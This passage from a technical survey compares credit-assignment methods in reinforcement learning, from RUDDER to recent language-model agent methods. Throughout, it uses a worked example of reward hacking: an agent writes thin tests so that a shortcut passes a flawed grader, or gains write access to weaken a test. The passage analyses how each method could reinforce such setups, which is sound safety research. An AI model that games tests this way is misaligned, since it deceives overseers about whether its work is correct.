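Their most demanding test was Minecraft, where a player has to gather resources and build a series of tools before mining a diamond. They rewarded the agent only for the diamond, and divided the task into 31 sub-tasks by aligning the ten shortest successful human demonstrations. Separate sub-agents first imitated the demonstrations for their own sub-task and then practised it with reinforcement learning. The full agent obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. If the sub-tasks were equally hard and independent, that would correspond to a success rate of about 80% on each, whereas a 50% rate would produce a diamond less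 than once in a billion attempts. The researchers believed that theirs was the first method to mine a diamond with learned sub-goals. Imitation also contributed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of redistribution.

Alignment ties early credit to what the demonstrators did, so its effect on an exploit depends on whether they used it. If all the demonstrations were honest, an agent that discovered the thin-tests exploit would still collect 10 points in total, but thin tests would match nothing in the shared pattern, so most of the credit would arrive in the final correction, as late as without redistribution. If several demonstrators had used the exploit, the alignment could mark thin tests as a sub-goal and reward them from the agent's first episode.

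### Later ways of dividing the return

A simpler approach drops the sequence model and assumes that the return is a sum of separate step rewards. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied an agent that sees only the total score of each episode, as when a person rates a whole car journey rather than every turn of the wheel. Each episode then gives one equation, and the method chooses the step rewards that fit all the equations best:

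$$\min_{\hat{r}} \sum_{\text{episodes}} \Big(R - \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

Here $R$ is the episode's total score. For environments with finitely many states, Efroni and colleagues proved that the agent's total shortfall against the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

The assumption that the return is a sum of per-step rewards fits poorly with multi-step reward hacking, in which neither step is enough alone. Suppose the model's only inputs are which tests the agent wrote and which submission it made. Fitted to the starting policy's episodes, the best sum gives thin tests 1 point more than thorough ones and the shortcut 5 points less than a full solution. The exploit, thin tests followed by the shortcut, is then worth 1.9 points instead of 10, and the best policy under the fitted rewards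 is thin tests followed by a full solution. This protection would not last, because once the agent writes thin tests 90% of the time, the shortcut averages 9 points and a full solution 6, so the next fit favours the exploit. If the description of the situation at step 20 includes the tests, the model can assign 10 points to a shortcut after thin tests. An ordinary value function then has to carry the credit back to step 3.

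Fitting step rewards this way is also ambiguous, because each episode provides only one return for hundreds of steps, and many ways of dividing it fit equally well. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method, IRCR, that avoids the ambiguity by assuming that all steps contributed equally. It gives each action the average return of the episodes that contain it. In the thin-tests example, thin tests would start with 6.4 points and thorough ones with 5.4. This ranks them correctly by the measured score, but the averages still contain noise from the unrelated rewards.

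Ren and colleagues sample a random subset of an episode's steps, 64 out of up to 1,000, scale up the sum of the model's predicted rewards for them, and train the model to match the return. They prove that this equals the least-squares fit plus a penalty on uneven rewards within an episode. With a subset of one step, the method reduces to uniform redistribution, and with all the steps it becomes the full fit. In tests with 30 runs per task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, it generally beat both RUDDER and uniform redistribution. A version without the penalty did worse on most tasks, which suggests that some smoothing helps when the data don't determine how to divide the return among steps.

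Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, went back to using a recurrent network. They cut each episode at a random point and train the network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the return. The reward for a step is the score of the episode through that step minus the score through the previous step. A second network then averages these differences over the histories that can lead to the same situation. On seven MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, the method beat RUDDER on all seven and the other two on most, though it was slightly behind them on one. In the four tasks where they varied the number of cuts, one or five worked best, while no cuts or a cut at every step worked poorly.

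The MuJoCo comparisons show less about delayed causes than one might expect from their 1,000-step episodes. They use tasks that normally give a reward at every step, mostly for moving forward, but withhold it until the end. The return is therefore a sum of step rewards, and a method does well by recovering those hidden rewards. Key-to-chest tasks and The Choice come closer to testing credit for a setup action whose value comes entirely from what happens later.

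These results are good evidence that return decomposition speeds up learning from delayed rewards when the reward function is correct. None of the tests, from The Choice to MuJoCo, used a flawed reward function, so they can't show how often the method would speed up learning the setup for an exploit, or whether agents would usually learn a legitimate skill first.

### When the predictor is wrong

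An inaccurate predictor gives a step a spurious reward when its prediction changes but the expected return does not. In the thin-tests example, a one-point error at a neutral step would be as large as the whole starting gap between thin and thorough tests. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM partly to reduce such errors, since its predictions change little unless it stores something new. A network without memory makes more of these errors because it has to predict the return afresh from every situation.

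The Atari results include several of these failures. On Hero, where the researchers found spurious rewards, the final score fell from 32,383 with plain PPO to 15,068 with RUDDER. They attributed the drop on Double Dunk to explaining away. On Qbert, the score fell from 28,763 to 16,631, which they attributed to the network overfitting to the first levels. These drops occurred despite a safeguard in the Atari version, which mixes the redistributed and original rewards according to the network's accuracy and uses only the original ones once the error in the final prediction reaches 20% of the maximum.

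RUDDER's final correction at least keeps such errors out of the total. The methods of Ren et al. and Lin et al. train the agent on the learned rewards alone, without this correction, so an error can change which policy earns the most reward. That could hide an exploit, as happened when the fitted sum for the exploit was 1.9 points, or create a new one if the model assigns too much reward to some step.

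Predictions also go out of date when the policy or the grader changes. Suppose the agent is taking the shortcut after 90% of its thin tests when the developers discover the problem and change the grader to score the shortcut 0. Until the network has learned from new episodes, it still predicts 9.6 after thin tests and still gives the agent 3.78 points for writing them. The agent then loses 9.6 points when it takes the shortcut, so the episode's total is correctly 0. A learner that judges each action only by its immediate reward would stop taking the shortcut but continue to reinforce thin tests until the network caught up. A learner that also counts later rewards would subtract the loss at step 20 from the points for the tests, and could correct both steps sooner.

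## Hindsight credit and value transport

Return decomposition works forward through an episode, while hindsight credit and value transport work back from a later moment. Hindsight credit compares how likely an action was, given the outcome, with how likely it was beforehand. Value transport sends predicted value directly to the earlier moment that the agent's memory recalls. Both can skip the unrelated steps in between.

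### Crediting an action by its outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) proposed training a second model alongside the policy. The policy gives $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The second model estimates $h$, the probability that the agent took $a$, given $s and a later event. If $h$ equals $\pi$, the later event carries no information about the action, so the action did not affect the event's probability. If $h$ is larger than $\pi$, the action made the event more likely.

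The later event can be the whole return, $R$. The advantage of an action is then

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, R)}\right) R\right]$$

where the average covers episodes in which the agent took $a$. The bracket is the credit, the share of the return that goes to the action. It is zero if other actions lead to the same return just as often, and negative if they lead to it more often.

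The later event can also be a situation, $s_k$, that the agent reaches $k$ steps later. Leaving out the immediate reward and any discount, the advantage is

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 1}\left(\frac{h(a \mid s, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right) r_k\right]$$

Here the average covers all episodes that pass through $s$, whichever action the agent took. One episode can therefore update every action, including those the agent didn't choose. Each later reward also has its own weight, so a reward that follows equally often from every action doesn't change how the actions compare.

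Learning $h$ is ordinary supervised learning on finished episodes, in which the model learns to predict the agent's action from the situation and the later event. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is easier than modelling the environment, because there are usually far fewer actions than situations. That advantage is probably smaller for a language-model agent whose action is a whole turn of text.

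If $h$ is exact, both formulas give the true advantage, so hindsight credit doesn't change which policy is best. The return form also requires $h$ to be above zero for every return the policy can produce, which means the action must sometimes lead to each of those returns.

### The thin-tests example in hindsight

Without the unrelated rewards, the starting policy writes thin tests 10% of the time and takes the shortcut 10% of the time. Only thin tests lead to a return of 10, so $h$ for thin tests is 1 at that return. A return of 6 is equally likely after thin and thorough tests, so $h$ for thin tests is 0.1 at that return, the same as the policy's probability of writing them.

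| Return after thin tests | How often | $h$ for thin tests | Credit, $1 - \pi/h$ | Credit times return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Hindsight credit gives thin tests 9 points after an exploit and nothing after an honest solution, so it uses the exploit's outcome to identify the setup. These credits average 0.9, the true advantage of thin tests. RUDDER has the same average but gives thin tests 0.9 in every episode.

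The coverage condition fails in this example. Thorough tests never lead to a return of 10, and the formula gives them an advantage of 0 instead of the true −0.1. Thin tests never lead to a return of 0, and the formula is right for them only because that missing return is 0. If every return were one point higher, the formula would give thin tests 0.99.

The error grows as the agent uses the exploit more often. Suppose the agent writes thin tests 90% of the time and follows them with the shortcut 90% of the time. Thorough tests then have a true advantage of −3.78, but the formula gives +4.32 because it leaves out the returns of 10 that thorough tests never reach. Training with this formula would push the agent away from thin tests until it wrote them slightly less than half the time. The same error would hold back the honest bug-reproducing script just as much.

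The unrelated rewards remove this error but make the credit less precise. They add a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 to every return, so any return can follow any action and the coverage condition holds. But a total of 10 is now usually a 6 from honest work plus a random gain. If the added amount is roughly normally distributed, $h$ for thin tests at a total of 10 falls from 1 to about 0.12, and their credit falls from 9 points to about 1.3.

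The exploit also stands out less if it scores the same as honest work. Suppose it earns 6 instead of 10, as it might under a pass-or-fail grader. A return of 6 is then slightly more common after thin tests, because they let shortcuts through. Thin tests get a credit of 0.09 in every episode that returns 6, whether the solution is honest or not. The average is still correct, at 0.54 points, but the credit doesn't distinguish the exploit from honest solutions.

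### Small tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both forms with a standard policy gradient on three very small problems, averaging 100 runs of each. In the first, the agent walks along a chain of states and can jump to the end from any of them. It loses a point for each step, so jumping is best. When the policy rarely jumps, ordinary estimates of the jump's advantage are poor because few episodes include a jump. The state form also learns from episodes without a jump, and it switched to jumping sooner.

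The second task is closer to a setup, because the first action determines whether the episode ends in a reward or a penalty. The states in between look identical and give random rewards. The state form performed best as the noise increased. The return form did about as well as the ordinary policy gradient, because it had to model the noise in the return. The third task has no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other's, and the two states give random rewards that overlap. Both forms beat the policy gradient, but when the researchers hid which state the agent had reached, only the return form still did.

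The theory does not explain all of the gain in the second task. In one version the agent estimated its return after only three steps, before the outcome was visible, so an exact $h$ would have been uninformative. The state form still helped, and Harutyunyan and colleagues traced this to $h$ adapting faster than the policy during training. They left the use of neural networks on larger problems to future work.

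### Attempts at scale

*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) reports that a straightforward version of the state form barely learned on Atari games. The hindsight model was slow to train, and the policy could not improve until the model had learned something useful. The updates were noisy because they had no value baseline. When returns could be negative, an inaccurate $h$ could also drive the policy to a single fixed action.

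The first change was to start the hindsight model from the policy's probabilities and have it learn only a correction, so it gave little false credit before it had learned anything. The second was to use potential-based shaping, with the value function as the potential, to replace the raw rewards with one-step advantages. The third was an optional cap that kept $h$ below three times the policy's probability.

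Alipov and colleagues compared the hindsight agent with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy gradient algorithm, on 32 games with three runs each. The hindsight agent did better on 10 games, about the same on 8 and worse on 12, and it learned nothing on the other 2. In Carnival, a shooting gallery, it learned to hit a well-hidden windmill that the A2C agent usually ignored. On the games the researchers examined closely, though, the model mostly credited actions just before a reward and gave almost no credit to earlier ones. In one of these games, StarGunner, A2C did as well as the hindsight agent when its horizon was cut to five steps. The researchers note that actions with long-term consequences are rare in these games, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the method can credit actions that lead to rewards much later.

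The return form divides by $h$, which causes a different problem. If a return rarely follows an action, $h$ is close to zero and the ratio $\pi/h$ becomes very large in the few episodes where it does. In *Hindsight-DICE*, Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) found that dividing directly made training erratic. Limiting the ratio to between 0 and 1 made training steadier but slowed learning. Their method, H-DICE, avoids the division. It trains three extra networks, for the return, the hindsight probability and the ratio itself, and resets them after every policy update.

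The experiments compared H-DICE with PPO and both versions of direct division on grid worlds, a lunar-landing game and simulated robots, with all the reward given at the end of the episode. With three seeds per task, H-DICE learned faster and reached higher returns on most tasks and roughly tied on two robot tasks. Its lead over PPO was larger in longer episodes. When the reward came at every step, H-DICE did slightly better than PPO on the landing game but learned much more slowly on a robot task.

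It is less clear that better credit caused these gains. Velu and colleagues report ratios for two actions at one position in a grid world, stepping towards a diamond and stepping into a fire. The directly computed ratios range from 0.006 to 4.019, but the H-DICE ratios are 0.139 for both actions when the return is −100, and 0.014 and 0.015 when it is 69. The credit at that position therefore hardly depended on which action the agent took, and the update nearly weighted actions by the whole return. The main experiments also kept the ratio below 1, so an action could not lose credit in an episode with a positive return. Steadier updates may explain much of the improvement.

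Velu and colleagues expect H-DICE to struggle when returns are only 0 or 1, because the hindsight model then has little to learn from. Many coding tasks use such rewards. In the thin-tests example, a pass-or-fail grader similarly reduced the credit for the setup from 0.9 to 0.09.

### Crediting rewards instead of states

The state form can also credit an action for features of the later state that are unrelated to the reward. Alipov and colleagues saw this in BeamRider, a game in which a ship shoots at targets. Three steps before a hit, with the shot already fired, the model credited every action that kept the ship still. The ship's position was part of the state in which the reward arrived, so staying still made that exact state more likely.

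A coding agent's repository would cause the same problem on a larger scale, because a hindsight model with access to the files at submission can always infer which tests the agent wrote. The table compares the credit for thin tests, multiplied by the final score, when the model has access to the files and when it has only the score.

| Episode | Share | Model sees the files | Model sees only the score |
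|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests, full solution | 81% | −6 | 0 |
| Thorough tests, shortcut | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Thin tests, full solution | 9% | +54 | 0 |
| Thin tests, shortcut | 1% | +90 | +90 |
| Average | | +0.9 | +0.9 |

Both averages are correct, but with the files visible, the average is correct only because large credits for honest episodes cancel out. The unrelated rewards at steps 4 to 19 also re-enter the credit, because the formula multiplies each of them by 9 after thin tests and by −1 after thorough ones. With only the score visible, all the credit comes from the exploit, and the unrelated rewards drop out because the tests don't affect them.

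Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed around this difference. According to *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), it weights each later reward by

$$\frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)} - 1$$

where $u$ is a description of the later step, typically just its reward. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes the change as crediting the rewarding event instead of the rewarding state, and says that it reduces the spurious credit in the original method. The formula doesn't divide by $h$, so it also gives thorough tests their correct advantage of −0.1.

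*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, which proposes a competing method, reports that COCOA gives no credit to actions without a causal effect, but that it can also give zero credit to an action that did have one. For instance, if thorough tests followed by an honest route earned 10 points just as often as thin tests did, a score of 10 would be no evidence of thin tests. The thin tests would then get no credit from an exploit episode, although the exploit needed them. The paper also reports that COCOA's credits don't add up to the total return.

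Better hindsight credit would probably help an agent learn the setup for an exploit most when the exploit earns a distinctive score. This is an inference from the formulas, since the experiments described here used honest rewards. Zhang, discussing a hindsight method for language-model agents, notes that knowing the outcome isn't enough to separate luck from causal contribution.

### How value transport works

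Temporal Value Transport (TVT), from Hung and colleagues, uses the agent's memory to identify the earlier moment that matters, rather than estimating how likely an action was. The agent stores a compressed record of every step. At each new step it produces search keys, compares them with the stored records and retrieves a weighted mixture of the closest matches. It also learns to predict the return still to come and to reconstruct its observations from the compressed record, which keeps useful detail in memory.

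A number called the read strength controls how sharply each search focuses on the best matches. When the read strength rises above a fixed threshold, TVT treats the retrieval as a link between the present and the recalled moment. It takes the value prediction $\hat{V}$ from just after the retrieval, at its strongest point $t'$, and adds part of it to the reward at each earlier step $t$:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat{V}_{t'+1}$$

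Here $w_{t'}[t]$ is the retrieval's attention weight on step $t$, and $\alpha$ is a discount for the transfer, set to 0.9 in one of the experiments. The policy then trains on the changed rewards as usual, with an ordinary discount for everything else. TVT skips recent steps because ordinary learning already reaches them. With a discount factor of 0.96, it skips the last 25 steps.

Needless retrievals would send value to irrelevant moments. Hung and colleagues limit them with a penalty equal to five millionths of the amount by which the read strength exceeds the threshold. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggested addressing the remaining bias by combining the two ideas, using memory to select the earlier moments and hindsight probabilities to set the credit.

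### The distractor tasks

Hung and colleagues tested TVT in simulated 3D rooms, on tasks where an apple-collecting phase separated the early action from the late reward. That phase usually lasted 30 seconds, or 450 steps. An agent that collected all the apples earned about 180 points on average, while most late rewards were 10 points or less. The researchers compared TVT with the same memory agent without value transport, a simpler memory agent that did not reconstruct its observations, and an LSTM agent with no separate memory.

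| Task | Early behaviour needed | Late reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Visual Match | Find a coloured square | 10 for choosing the matching square, 1 for another | Only TVT learned to look for the square |
| Key-to-Door | Pick up a key | 10 behind a locked door | Only TVT picked up the key reliably |
| Two Negative Keys | Choose the less harmful key | −1, −10, or −20 with no key | TVT solved it |
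| Key-to-Door-to-Match | Pick up a key, then open a door to see a square | 10 for the matching square, 1 for another | TVT solved it; the others scored at chance |
| Latent Information Acquisition | Touch three objects to learn which are good | 20 for each good object, −10 for each bad one | TVT usually touched all three; the memory agent without transport touched about one |

Each learning curve averages five runs. TVT also solved Active Visual Match with a 60-second distractor. With the usual 30-second distractor, it learned faster than the memory agent did when the apples were worth nothing. In Key-to-Door, the return that TVT used for early actions had nearly a hundred times less variance than the undiscounted return. An LSTM agent without a discount could also learn to pick up the key, but only when the apple reward varied little.

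In a version of the task where it starts out facing the coloured square, the memory agent without transport succeeded at every delay from 0 to 60 seconds, in roughly the same number of episodes. The agent needed TVT to learn to search for the square. During training, the TVT agent first strengthened its retrievals and only later earned the late reward reliably.

Key-to-Door shows that the late phase doesn't have to closely resemble the early one for credit to reach the early phase. The best action at the door is to walk forward whether or not the agent has the key, so the policy doesn't need the memory. The agent still recalled the key, because predicting its reward required knowing whether it had one. Changing the key's colour made no difference. Any early event that helps predict the late reward could therefore attract credit.

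### If the recalled moment were a setup

None of these tasks had a flawed reward, so TVT's effect on a reward hack has to be inferred from the algorithm. In the thin-tests example, the measured score depends on which tests the agent wrote. An agent with this kind of memory would have reason to recall step 3 just before it submits, to predict its score and to decide whether to take the shortcut. TVT would then transfer the predicted score back to the step where the agent wrote the tests.

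This could undo the protection that a short discount gives. In the earlier example with a style checker and a discount factor of 0.9, honest work is the better choice at step 3, worth 1.00 points against 0.67 for the exploit. Suppose the agent still learns to take the shortcut when its tests happen to be thin. Just before submitting, it then predicts a value of 10 after thin tests and 6 after thorough ones. If it recalls the tests with full attention and $\alpha$ is 0.9, TVT adds 9 points to thin tests and 5.4 to thorough ones, so at step 3 the exploit is worth 9.67 and honest work 6.40. The agent would then write thin tests on purpose to set up an exploit it had previously used only when the chance arose.

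The outcome also depends on when the agent recalls the tests. If it recalls them only when they are thin, thorough tests receive no transferred value and the bias towards the exploit is larger. If it recalls only thorough tests, TVT would favour honest work. The reading cost is unlikely to stop the agent from recalling only thin tests, because it discourages strong retrievals in general, and recalling thin tests can still be worthwhile if it improves the score prediction.

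TVT transfers a predicted value, so the setup earns credit even if the exploit doesn't follow. When the agent takes the shortcut after 90% of its thin tests, the predicted score is 9.6 and step 3 receives 8.64 points, including in episodes where the agent submits a full solution and scores 6. If the developers fix the grader, the extra reward continues until the value function learns the new scores. RUDDER's final correction would remove this kind of error within the same episode, but TVT has no such step.

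TVT can also assign credit across longer chains of actions. In Key-to-Door-to-Match, the agent had to pick up a key to see a square that it needed later, and TVT's value predictions rose at both early stages. An exploit with two preparatory steps, such as gaining write access to a test folder and then weakening a test in it, has the same structure. TVT could reinforce both steps if the agent recalled the weakened test when it submitted and recalled gaining access when it weakened the test.

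## Step-level credit in language-model agents

Return decomposition and value transport come from work on games and simulated robots. Much of the recent work on language-model agents starts instead from GRPO, which needs no value function, and adds a separate learning signal for each step. The designs differ mainly in the source of that signal, which can be other attempts that passed through the same situation, the model's own judgement in hindsight, preferences between whole attempts, or replays of a saved state with a different action.

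### One signal for the whole episode

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), every step of attempt $i$ gets the same advantage, computed from the attempt's reward $R_i$ and the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards in its group of attempts:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a group of eight attempts at the thin-tests task contains six full solutions after thorough tests, one shortcut that thorough tests caught, and one exploit. Leaving out the unrelated rewards, the mean score is 5.75 and the standard deviation is 2.54. Each step gets an advantage of +1.68 in the exploit, +0.10 in an honest solution, and −2.27 in the caught shortcut. GRPO therefore reinforces writing thin tests as strongly as taking the shortcut, from the first update. It also gives +1.68 to the sixteen steps in between, which contributed nothing, and only averaging over many groups removes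 that error.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point to a further fault in this scheme: the baseline is an average from the start of the task, so it becomes a poor reference as the episode goes on. For example, an agent that writes thin tests and then submits a full solution scores 6, slightly above the group's mean, so GRPO reinforces the submission. But the starting policy averages 6.4 once thin tests are in place, so the submission was 0.4 points worse than usual. Over many episodes, GRPO still moves the agent towards the shortcut, because after thin tests it reinforces shortcuts much more strongly than full solutions. With an accurate baseline for each step, the agent would learn the shortcut from less data.

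### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, 2025) adds a step-level advantage to the one GRPO computes. As *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the algorithm finds identical states across the attempts in a group, such as the same page of a web shop, and collects the actions the agent took from each. For each action, it takes the discounted return that followed, subtracts the average for that state, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage with a fixed weight.

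GiGPO can compare steps only when attempts reach the same state. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* that this is rare in open-ended language tasks. In the thin-tests example, attempts might still share a state at step 3, so GiGPO could compare thin tests with thorough ones there. By step 20 each attempt would have its own files, so GiGPO would have no shared state at which to compare them.

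The local signal can also be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues give an example from WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent has to buy an item that matches a description. In two attempts, the agent clicked the same correct flavour on the same product page. It finished one attempt in 8 steps, but in the other it wandered back through the search results and finished in 23. GiGPO gave the click a credit of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent washed a pot instead of cooling it in four attempts at a task that required a cooled pot. One attempt succeeded anyway through later actions, and GiGPO gave its washing step +4.13, compared with −0.74 in the three failures.

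The shopping example also suggests a bias towards exploits that save work. Suppose a grader gives only a pass or a fail, and the discount factor is 0.95. An exploit that finishes 5 steps after the shared state has a discounted return of 0.77, while an honest solution that takes 20 steps has 0.36. Both pass, so GRPO gives them equal credit, but the local comparison gives the exploit more.

AdaStep replaces GiGPO's fixed weight with one that depends on how reliable the local signal is at each state. Wang and colleagues look for the weight that brings the estimated advantage closest, in mean squared error, to the true one. If the attempts are independent samples, the best weight is

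$$w(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s,a)]}$$

The numerator is the variation in return that comes from the choice of action. The extra term in the denominator is the variation that remains when the action is held fixed, which comes from later choices and chance. A weight near 1 means that the action largely determined the outcome, and a weight near 0 means that the difference between returns is mostly noise.

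For the thin-tests example, again without the unrelated rewards, the formula gives these weights at step 3 when the agent writes thin tests 10% of the time:

| Shortcut rate after thin tests | Shortcut rate after thorough tests | Weight at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.89 |

At first, AdaStep would give almost no weight to the local credit for the setup, because the tests hardly affect the score until the agent knows how to use them. At step 20, if several attempts did share the state after thin tests, the weight would be 1, since the submission alone determines the score. The exploit would therefore get full local credit first, and the setup would get more as the agent used the exploit more often.

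This filter is weakest for rare behaviour. To estimate the weight, AdaStep needs at least two different actions from a state and at least two returns for each. Otherwise it uses a weight of 1, which worked better than 0 or the batch average in the researchers' experiments. An agent that only once writes tests that check little from a shared state would therefore get the full local credit, however noisy.

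Wang and colleagues tested AdaStep with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. Its success rate was 0.5 to 9.4 percentage points higher than GiGPO's in every combination. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WebShop, AdaStep reached 82.4% and GiGPO 77.6%. On 3,666 groups of WebShop states, AdaStep's credits were also closer than GiGPO's to reference values that the researchers computed from separate samples, so the gain probably comes partly from more accurate credit.

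### Having the model judge its own steps

HCAPO (Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), the method that Tan and colleagues propose, adapts hindsight credit to language models. Instead of training a second model to estimate how probable an action is given the outcome, it uses the agent's own model. It puts the successful outcome into the prompt, asks how probable each action in the episode now is, and turns the average log-probability of the action's tokens into a score $\pi_{\text{hind}}$. The credit ratio for step $t$ is

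$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}$$

with upper and lower limits to prevent extreme values. HCAPO multiplies the discounted final reward by this ratio, normalizes the result within the group, and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts it sets negative hindsight signals to zero.

HCAPO's denominator differs greatly from the theory's. In the original method, the denominator is the probability that the policy gave the action before the outcome was known. HCAPO instead uses the average hindsight score of all the steps in the episode, so it compares different steps with each other. Suppose the agent writes thin tests 10% of the time, and knowing that the attempt succeeded raises this probability to 50%. The original ratio is 5. If the steps in the episode average a hindsight score of 0.8, HCAPO's ratio is about 0.6, and thin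 tests get less credit than a routine step that the model would have taken regardless of the outcome. HCAPO might therefore give less credit than exact hindsight would to an unusual step that sets up a reward hack, and also to an unusual honest step.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HCAPO raised success from GRPO's 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, averaged over three seeds. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions brought ALFWorld to 96.9%. GiGPO, which compares actions at shared states, achieved most of the same improvement over GRPO, scoring 72.8% on WebShop and 90.8% on ALFWorld. Tan and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the baselines, but kept the same settings.

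Tan and colleagues also found that HCAPO agents solved WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, and took fewer actions that the model rated as unhelpful in hindsight. They read this as evidence that the method identifies wasted steps, but the discount on the final reward also favours short episodes and may explain some of the difference. The scoring pass took about 8% of the training time. Tan and colleagues expect the credit to be less precise in small models, which reason less well about past actions.

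### Learning step rewards from preferences

iStar (implicit step rewards for agentic RL), from Liu and colleagues, trains a process reward model, a learned model that scores intermediate steps, without any labels for the steps. An outcome checker sorts finished attempts into better and worse ones. The reward model is itself a language model, and training raises the probability that it gives to the better attempt of each pair, relative to the agent's previous version. The reward for a step is then

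$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous agent, both given the history so far, and $\beta$ sets the scale. A step earns a positive reward if the reward model thinks it more likely than the previous agent did. Liu and colleagues show that these rewards, summed over an attempt, act as the score that predicts which of two attempts the checker prefers. They normalize the step rewards across the group and add them to the usual advantage for the whole episode.

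A flaw in the checker would carry over into the preferences. If the grader in the thin-tests example were pass-or-fail, the exploit would earn the same 6 as honest work, and the only failing attempts would be shortcuts taken after thorough tests. Thin tests would never appear in the losing attempt of a pair, so the reward model would learn to favour them, even in episodes where the agent then wrote a full solution. Pairing an exploit with a caught shortcut would teach this preference especially clearly, because the two attempts differ only in their tests.

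Liu and colleagues added iStar to RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others, and success on WebShop rose from 77.4% to 86.5%. On VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible, success rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. They also tested it on SOTOPIA, where agents pursue private goals in conversation and another model scores the results. They reported gains of 14% and 48% on the hard scenarios, but these are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7% of the baseline scores.

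In an ablation run with a single seed, adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing the advantage gave a success rate of 81.3% on WebShop, against 89.1% for the standard design, which computes two advantages and then combines them. Liu and colleagues conclude that credit should depend on final success "to prevent speculative reward exploitation", but this is an interpretation, because the experiment measured success and not exploitation. Making credit depend on final success also would not prevent an exploit that the checker counts as a success.

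### Replaying a different action

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces PCCC-RL (prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit), which measures credit by experiment. The agent answers questions by searching, reading and checking passages. At a saved decision point, the method restores the state of the tools and runs both the agent's chosen action and an alternative from there. The same frozen policy finishes both branches. Each branch scores 1 if the final answer is correct and the agent cites the complete set of supporting evidence, and 0 otherwise. The difference $D$ between the two scores is one noisy measurement of the action's credit.

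The alternative must depend only on what came before the decision. If it could depend on the chosen action, it could always equal that action, so the difference would always be zero and the agent would learn nothing. Meng and colleagues prove that with a history-only alternative, the average update follows the gradient of the original score. PCCC-RL therefore estimates the same objective with less noise, so an exploit that is best under the score stays best.

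Replaying every action would be too expensive, so a predictor first gives each action a provisional credit $d$. The method then replays each action with a known probability $q$ and corrects the prediction:

$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the replay took place and 0 otherwise. The correction makes the credit right on average even if the predictor is poor. The price is occasional very large values. With a prediction of 0.1, a replay probability of 0.05 and an observed difference of 1, the credit is 18.1. Meng and colleagues spend more replays where the predictor is uncertain and the action has a large effect on the update.

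In the thin-tests example, replay would reveal the setup quickly. Suppose it compares thin tests with thorough ones at step 3 and uses the same random draws in both branches, as PCCC-RL does to reduce noise, so that the unrelated rewards cancel. The two branches then differ by 10 in reward if the agent takes the shortcut and by 0 otherwise. By the sample-size formula used earlier, about 36 pairs of branches are enough to detect the gap at a 10% shortcut rate, compared with 147 ordinary episodes of each kind. Replay can also try thin tests as the alternative when the agent hasn't chosen them.

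Meng and colleagues checked the accuracy of the credit in a small artificial environment where they could compute the exact credit for 2,000 decisions. The typical error was 0.116 for the predictor alone and 0.067 after correction. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of questions that require facts from several passages. The joint exact match, the share of questions with both the right answer and complete evidence, reached 56.71% on HotpotQA and 36.82% on MuSiQue. These scores are 4.19 and 3.86 points above those of a baseline that has the same replay access, fits a scoring model to the replay results, and applies no correction during the update.

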